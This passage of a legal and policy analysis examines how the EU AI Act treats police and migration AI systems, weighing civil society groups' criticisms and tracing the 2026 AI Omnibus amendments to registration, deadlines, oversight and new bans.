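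The groups' first objection, that Article 27 does not expressly require the agency to prevent harm, is correct. If the agency finds that the software wrongly flags travellers from some countries far more often than others, Article 27 requires it to record that risk and plan a response, but not to correct the software or leave it switched off. Other laws partly fill the gap. The EU Charter prohibits discrimination whatever the assessment contains, and data protection law requires the agency to assess high-risk processing and consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce the risk sufficiently. The agency could therefore comply with Article 27 and still break other laws, but someone would have to discover the problem and challenge it.

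The groups also objected that lawmakers had, late in the negotiations, removed a duty to consult outsiders. A recital says that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but the agency decides whether to do so. The loss of this duty matters for border software because organisations that help migrants may notice a pattern of wrongful stops that the agency has missed.

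Their third objection was that police and migration authorities need not publish even a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessments, which makes poor assessments harder to spot. Statewatch cites an analysis of ten such assessments for AI systems, which found that they differed sharply in length and completeness.

The groups added that an authority could even avoid sending its results to the regulator by citing "exceptional reasons of public security". This exemption is narrower than they suggested. It applies where the regulator, a market surveillance authority, has authorised the temporary use of a system that has not yet completed its conformity assessment, so the regulator already knows about the system. In an emergency, police may start using the system before it is authorised, but they must request authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop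 and discard the results.

### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 of the Act allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. A registered association is a legal person, and it does not have to show that the infringement harmed it. The groups were therefore wrong to write that the Act does not enable public interest organisations to complain to national supervisory authorities.

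The civil society groups were right that the AI Act gives organisations no general right to represent victims. But data protection law lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, including about the police. An organisation could therefore complain about the scoring software in its own name under the AI Act and on a traveller's behalf under data protection law, often to the same authority.

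The groups' broader criticism, that the right to complain "lacks teeth", is more convincing. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not give complainants a right to a decision, or a right to go to court if the authority does nothing. The EU's general data protection law does let complainants go to court in that case.

People cannot complain about a system unless they know it exists. Deployers must normally tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but police may delay or withhold this information to avoid obstructing an investigation.

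Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies to decisions by police and migration authorities unless EU or national law makes an exception. Statewatch found it unclear whether any exceptions already existed.

The right covers only people in the EU, which excludes most applicants for visas and travel authorisations. They would have to rely on data protection law or the EU Charter. The Court of Justice gave them some help in a ruling on the surveillance of air passengers. It warned that opaque AI might deprive people of an effective remedy by making it impossible to understand why a program had flagged them.

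If the border agency's software gives a traveller a high risk score and guards question her for an hour before letting her in, she probably has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because the questioning is unlikely to count as a significant decision. If they refuse her entry partly because of the score, she probably does have that right. If an embassy refuses a visa to an applicant in Nairobi because of a similar score, the applicant cannot use Article 86 at all.

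### Oversight by data protection authorities

The public cannot see these systems in the register, but regulators can supervise them. The market surveillance authority for police and migration systems is generally the national data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU agencies such as Frontex and Europol. These authorities can read the register's closed section and demand technical documentation.

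The data protection authorities that oversee these systems have limited access to information about them. If a police or migration authority developed the system itself, the documentation stays on its premises, and only staff with security clearance may see it. National authorities must consult the police or migration authority before they share information about its system with each other or the Commission, and they may not share sensitive operational data. Statewatch also cites a 2021 European Data Protection Board study, which found that 80% of data protection authorities had too little funding to carry out their legal tasks.

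A dispute at Europol shows both the strength and the weakness of this kind of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor relied on the agency to report the problem. In 2019 Europol's director told the Supervisor that the agency's handling of large datasets raised "major compliance issues". The Supervisor admonished Europol in 2020 and, at the beginning of 2022, ordered it to delete data. That June, lawmakers overrode the Supervisor by changing the law to let Europol keep processing data on people with no established link to crime.

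### A separate regime for migrants

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes several of the groups behind the joint analysis, has campaigned on AI and migration since February 2023. After Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the coalition argued in EDRi's *A dangerous precedent* that the exceptions together create a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities. It also criticized lawmakers for refusing to ban discriminatory risk assessments in migration, or predictive analytics that help authorities push people back across a border.

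The coalition's strongest example is emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work and in school but allows at borders, where it classes AI lie detectors only as high-risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor pointed out that the reason for the ban, the imbalance of power between the people involved, applies even more strongly to police and border control.

However, the joint analysis's claim that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration is too strong. According to the European Commission, the ban on social scoring may cover systems that rank migrants' general trustworthiness over time, and the ban on crime prediction may cover tools said to detect criminal intent at a border. The ban on live facial recognition by police covers the street outside a border checkpoint but not the checkpoint itself, which the Commission does not consider a publicly accessible space.

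The high-risk duties also weaken the claim that the Act creates a parallel framework for police and migration authorities. The company that sells them the scoring software has largely the same duties as one that sells a recruitment tool. The main difference is how much the public can find out. The coalition's word "impunity" is therefore too strong, though few people outside the authorities will be able to check whether the duties are met.

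The rules for the EU's large databases fit the coalition's description better. Statewatch reports that AI systems in use in these databases before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The databases include Eurodac, ETIAS, the Visa Information System and the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts. Statewatch calls this a total exemption, but the Act's bans still apply to the databases during that period.

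If the border agency starts using its scoring software before the high-risk duties take effect, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, though the duties apply sooner if the design changes significantly. This is stricter than the rule for private companies, which only have to bring such older systems into line if the design changes significantly. The profiling in ETIAS would be high-risk under the Commission's interpretation, and it will cover far more people than one country's software, yet it can have almost five months longer to comply. Until then, the main limits on it come from data protection law, the EU Charter and the ETIAS regulation, which prohibits risk indicators that reveal a person's race or religion but permits indicators based on nationality.

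## Responses to the verdict and the 2026 amendments

### Reception in 2024

Specialist journalists covered the groups' criticism at length. In April 2024, Biometric Update's *Rights groups criticize EU AI Act for inadequate protections against potential abuse* opened by saying that "no one is happy" with the finished Act. The reporter quoted Amnesty International and ECNL on the exceptions for police, migration control and national security, but nobody who defended those exceptions. The reporter also asked whether people would know when an AI system had violated their rights.

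Parliament's two lead negotiators had defended the law on 13 March, when Parliament approved the text. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, credited Parliament with banning unacceptable uses of AI and protecting workers and citizens. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, presented the law as the start of a new way of governing technology. Both spoke three weeks before the joint analysis appeared, so they were not answering the groups. The closest official answers to particular objections are in the Act's recitals, which give reasons for the national security exclusion and the lighter rules on recorded footage, and in the 2025 guidelines, where the Commission rejected most of what the groups wanted on policing.

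Legal scholars disagreed about whether the Act was too weak or too strict. In a 2024 article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford found loopholes much like the ones the groups had listed. She blamed lobbying by large technology companies and member states for the Act's reliance on self-certification, its weak oversight and its broad exceptions. Her article gave the groups' reading of the text academic support, though she too was judging a law that had barely begun to apply.

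In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. This doesn't directly contradict the civil society groups, who objected mainly to the exceptions for public authorities. The Act could require too much paperwork from a company that sells exam-marking software and still not make a border agency disclose enough to the public about what it does.

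### From criticising the Act to defending it

EDRi's tone had softened by 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force. On social media, it asked whether the law had delivered on human rights and answered "Not really", but saw "some silver linings". It linked both to a new statement calling the law a "modest step" and to the joint analysis, so it had not withdrawn the earlier verdict. It now wanted lawmakers to apply the Act properly, fill the remaining gaps, stop unlawful uses quickly and adopt national bans on the most dangerous systems.

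In 2025 the groups began to defend the Act against amendment. A joint letter that July opposed both delaying and reopening it. Before the final negotiations in 2026, forty organisations, including nearly all of those behind the 2024 analysis, signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. They pointed out that more than 133 organisations and experts had already asked the Commission to leave the Act alone.

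*AI Omnibus* (2026) explained how ECNL could remain critical of the Act while objecting to dismantling "the few hard-won safeguards before they even began to apply". The two positions are consistent because in 2024 the groups had compared the Act with the law they wanted, whereas in 2026 they were comparing it with a weaker one.

The positions are harder to reconcile where the groups had described a safeguard as worse than existing law. In 2024 they objected that the rule on searching recorded footage set a lower threshold than data protection law. If they were right, people lose little when lawmakers postpone that rule, and more when they postpone the impact assessments and the register of public authorities' systems, which the groups had welcomed.

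The groups also wanted changes to the Act, such as an export ban, while telling lawmakers not to reopen it. They argued that Article 112 already provides for a regular review of the prohibited practices, with time to consult the people affected. But that review depends on the Commission, which had proposed no new bans in the Omnibus.

### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before most high-risk duties were due to start. It published a separate data protection proposal, the Data Omnibus, at the same time. The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Omnibus in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

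EDRi and its partners urged Parliament to reject the deal, but on 16 June Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 135 of the abstentions came from three groups on the right: the Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The abstentions are therefore not a sign of support for EDRi and its partners. The Left cast 31 of the 57 votes against. The Greens voted 35 to 2 in favour, with 9 abstentions.

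The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Parliament and the Council had changed the Commission's proposal considerably. The table draws on the account of the negotiations in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, and on a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
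|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Six or twelve months after the Commission confirms that standards and other tools are ready | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| Systems that providers declare not high-risk | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| AI literacy of staff | No direct duty on companies | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
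| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Use where necessary | Use where strictly necessary |
| AI-generated intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Two new bans |

### The delay and the exemption for older systems

The new date for Annex III systems is 16 months later than the original, though EDRi and ECNL both put the delay at 15 months. These systems include most of the police and migration tools that concerned the groups.

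The delay will last much longer for some systems, because private companies' older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) make clear that this exemption covers a whole model, not just the copies already sold. A company that sold one licence for a CV-screening program in November 2027 could then sell the same program to thousands of other employers without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it did not significantly change the design.

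EDRi warned that companies would have a reason to rush products out before the deadline. They do have that incentive, but how much they gain from it depends on how often they change their software.

Systems intended for public authorities have the fixed 2030 deadline instead. This deadline was already in the 2024 Act, although Cooley lists it as new. The Omnibus only increased the number of systems that benefit from it. Under the original timetable, if a police force had started using a newly developed profiling tool in March 2027, the high-risk duties would have applied from the first day. The force and its supplier now have more than three years to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly before the deadline.

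### Registration and oversight

The Commission planned to end the registration requirement for providers that use the Article 6(3) filter to declare a listed system not high-risk. Regulators could still have asked these providers for their reasons, but they would not have known to ask about a system they had never heard of.

Parliament and the Council rejected the plan but cut the public entry's summary of the provider's reasons and its list of member states where the system is available. ECNL wrote that the justification for the exemption was gone, which slightly overstates the change, because the provider must still name the condition it relies on. A researcher could therefore see that a company considers its recruitment software a narrow procedural tool, but not why, or in which countries the software is available. The closed section for police and migration systems uses the same set of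 details, so regulators apparently lose the list of countries there too.

EU lawmakers justified the shorter entry in the recitals by citing the low risk of these systems. This assumes that providers have classified them correctly, but outsiders would use the register to check this. The saving also seems small, since providers must write down their reasons anyway, and the Open Letter pointed out that the deleted information was "readily available".

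The change to Article 77 affects equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights. Under the 2024 text, they could request documentation directly from a company or authority using a high-risk system. The Omnibus makes them request it from the market surveillance authority, which must provide it or obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay. The groups feared that this would slow investigations and weaken the bodies' independence.

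Lawmakers added that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies and authorities directly, and required the market surveillance authority to cooperate with the bodies. This largely protects bodies with strong powers under national law, but a body without such powers now depends on another authority, including when it investigates the police.

The amendments left fundamental rights impact assessments largely unchanged, but deployers can now refer to, or copy from, their data protection assessment where the two overlap. EDRi worried that some would treat the data protection assessment as a complete substitute, although it often focuses on data security and misses other harms. ECNL was less concerned and noted that it had recommended cross-references in its own guide. How the change works in practice will partly depend on a questionnaire that the AI Office, the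 Commission's body for enforcing parts of the Act, must develop.

### Other changes to the safeguards

Before the Omnibus, the Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. Lawmakers argued that tools for assessing permit applications, for example, can discriminate even when they are not high-risk. A developer often cannot measure discrimination against a group without knowing who belongs to it. EDRi replied that the change would make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, with little oversight of systems outside the high-risk category.

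The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028. EDRi objected that machinery law was not designed to deal with bias or worker monitoring. But software used to monitor workers may still be high-risk under the employment entry in Annex III, so the gap could be narrower than EDRi suggested.

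Companies with fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million may now use simplified technical documentation, previously reserved for smaller firms. EDRi is right that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of its products. A firm with 600 employees could supply facial recognition to every police force in a country. The simplified form doesn't exempt such a firm from the high-risk requirements, though, and the effect of the change will depend on how much information the Commission leaves out of the form.

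In its June analysis, EDRi gave the Omnibus no credit for its new enforcement powers. The AI Office can now inspect premises, demand access to systems and fine companies. These powers apply when it supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, or systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. But they do little to address the groups' main concerns, because national authorities remain responsible for systems provided by police and border authorities.

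### The new bans

The two bans on sexual material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that they followed a scandal involving the chatbot Grok. The first ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material.

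A provider may not sell a system designed to produce such material. A provider also breaks the ban if its general image generator lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such material.

EDRi accepted that the harms were severe but feared that a broad ban on intimate images would lead companies to block lawful adult content and sexual health information. Lawmakers had tried to limit this risk by excluding consensual images, cartoons and nudity that does not depict an identifiable person. EDRi also objected to adding bans through a procedure meant for technical simplification. In its summary, *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi complained that emotion recognition on migrants remained legal. The new bans show that lawmakers could extend Article 5 within months when they wanted to.

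### The case for the delay and the groups' reply

Officials justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards were not ready, many member states had not set up their enforcement authorities, and lawmakers expected compliance to cost more than planned. The European Commission said in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the new dates would help ensure that standards were in place first, while preserving the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. Parliament wanted to prevent legal uncertainty. Its negotiator Arba Kokalari, quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, said the deal would "pause the high-risk requirements" and help start-ups. The Council, in a statement the EEAS republished as *Artificial Intelligence*, called the law a step towards a more competitive Europe.

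EDRi published its reply in June 2026 with eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL. They argued that the Commission should have dealt with late preparation by supplying guidance, funding regulators and setting a clear timetable. They also criticised the Commission for preparing the proposal without a proper impact assessment and after "reality check" meetings mainly with industry. ECNL added that the Advisory Forum, which the Act created for outside advice, still did not exist in May 2026.

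Missing standards are a good reason to give providers more time, because without standards each company would have had to work out for itself how to show that its system was accurate and robust enough. They are a weaker reason to postpone duties that do not depend on standards. A judge can decide whether police may search recorded footage, and an agency can list the people its software might harm, without waiting for a standards body. Lawmakers postponed both of these duties along with the technical requirements. The agency's assessment would be poorer without the provider's documentation, but the judge's decision would be little affected.

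The groups most feared the precedent. If companies can persuade lawmakers to reopen a law before it applies, they get a second chance to lobby against rules they failed to stop the first time. The Omnibus makes this fear plausible, but lobbying may not have been the main reason for it, because the standards were also late.

The deal did not satisfy the Act's critics on the other side either. Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought time. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that businesses found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated.

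### What the groups influenced

ECNL credited civil society with stopping the plan to end registration. EDRi wrote more cautiously that civil society had "pushed hard" against it "together with many partners". The groups did campaign against the plan, but their Open Letter cannot explain the change, because it shows that Parliament and the Council had both restored registration before the final negotiations began. Earlier lobbying may have helped. The groups got part of what they asked for, but the public record does not establish that they caused it.

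The groups' role in preserving impact assessments is equally uncertain. Some companies had wanted to abolish the assessments, and the final text resembles ECNL's earlier advice on cross-references, but lawmakers could have reached the same compromise without it. The groups clearly failed to achieve their larger aims, as Parliament and the Council did not reject the Omnibus, restore the full register entry or keep the original start date.

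### What the Omnibus left alone

Most of the groups' complaints from 2024 concern provisions that the Omnibus did not change. The national security exclusion remains, as do the exceptions for live facial recognition and the permission for police and border guards to use emotion recognition. Providers can still use the Article 6(3) filter, and police and migration authorities still register their systems in a closed section. Lawmakers did not add a duty to act on impact assessment findings or a general right for organisations to represent victims.

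ECNL considered the Data Omnibus a greater threat than the AI Omnibus. In the Data Omnibus, still under negotiation in May 2026, the Commission proposed making the definition of personal data depend more on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person. The AI Act uses the concept of profiling from data protection law, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A developer could therefore argue that its data is not personal, so its system does no profiling and may use the Article 6(3) filter. The argument would fail for software that scores named travellers, but it might work for a company that analyses coded records and leaves its customer to match them to people.
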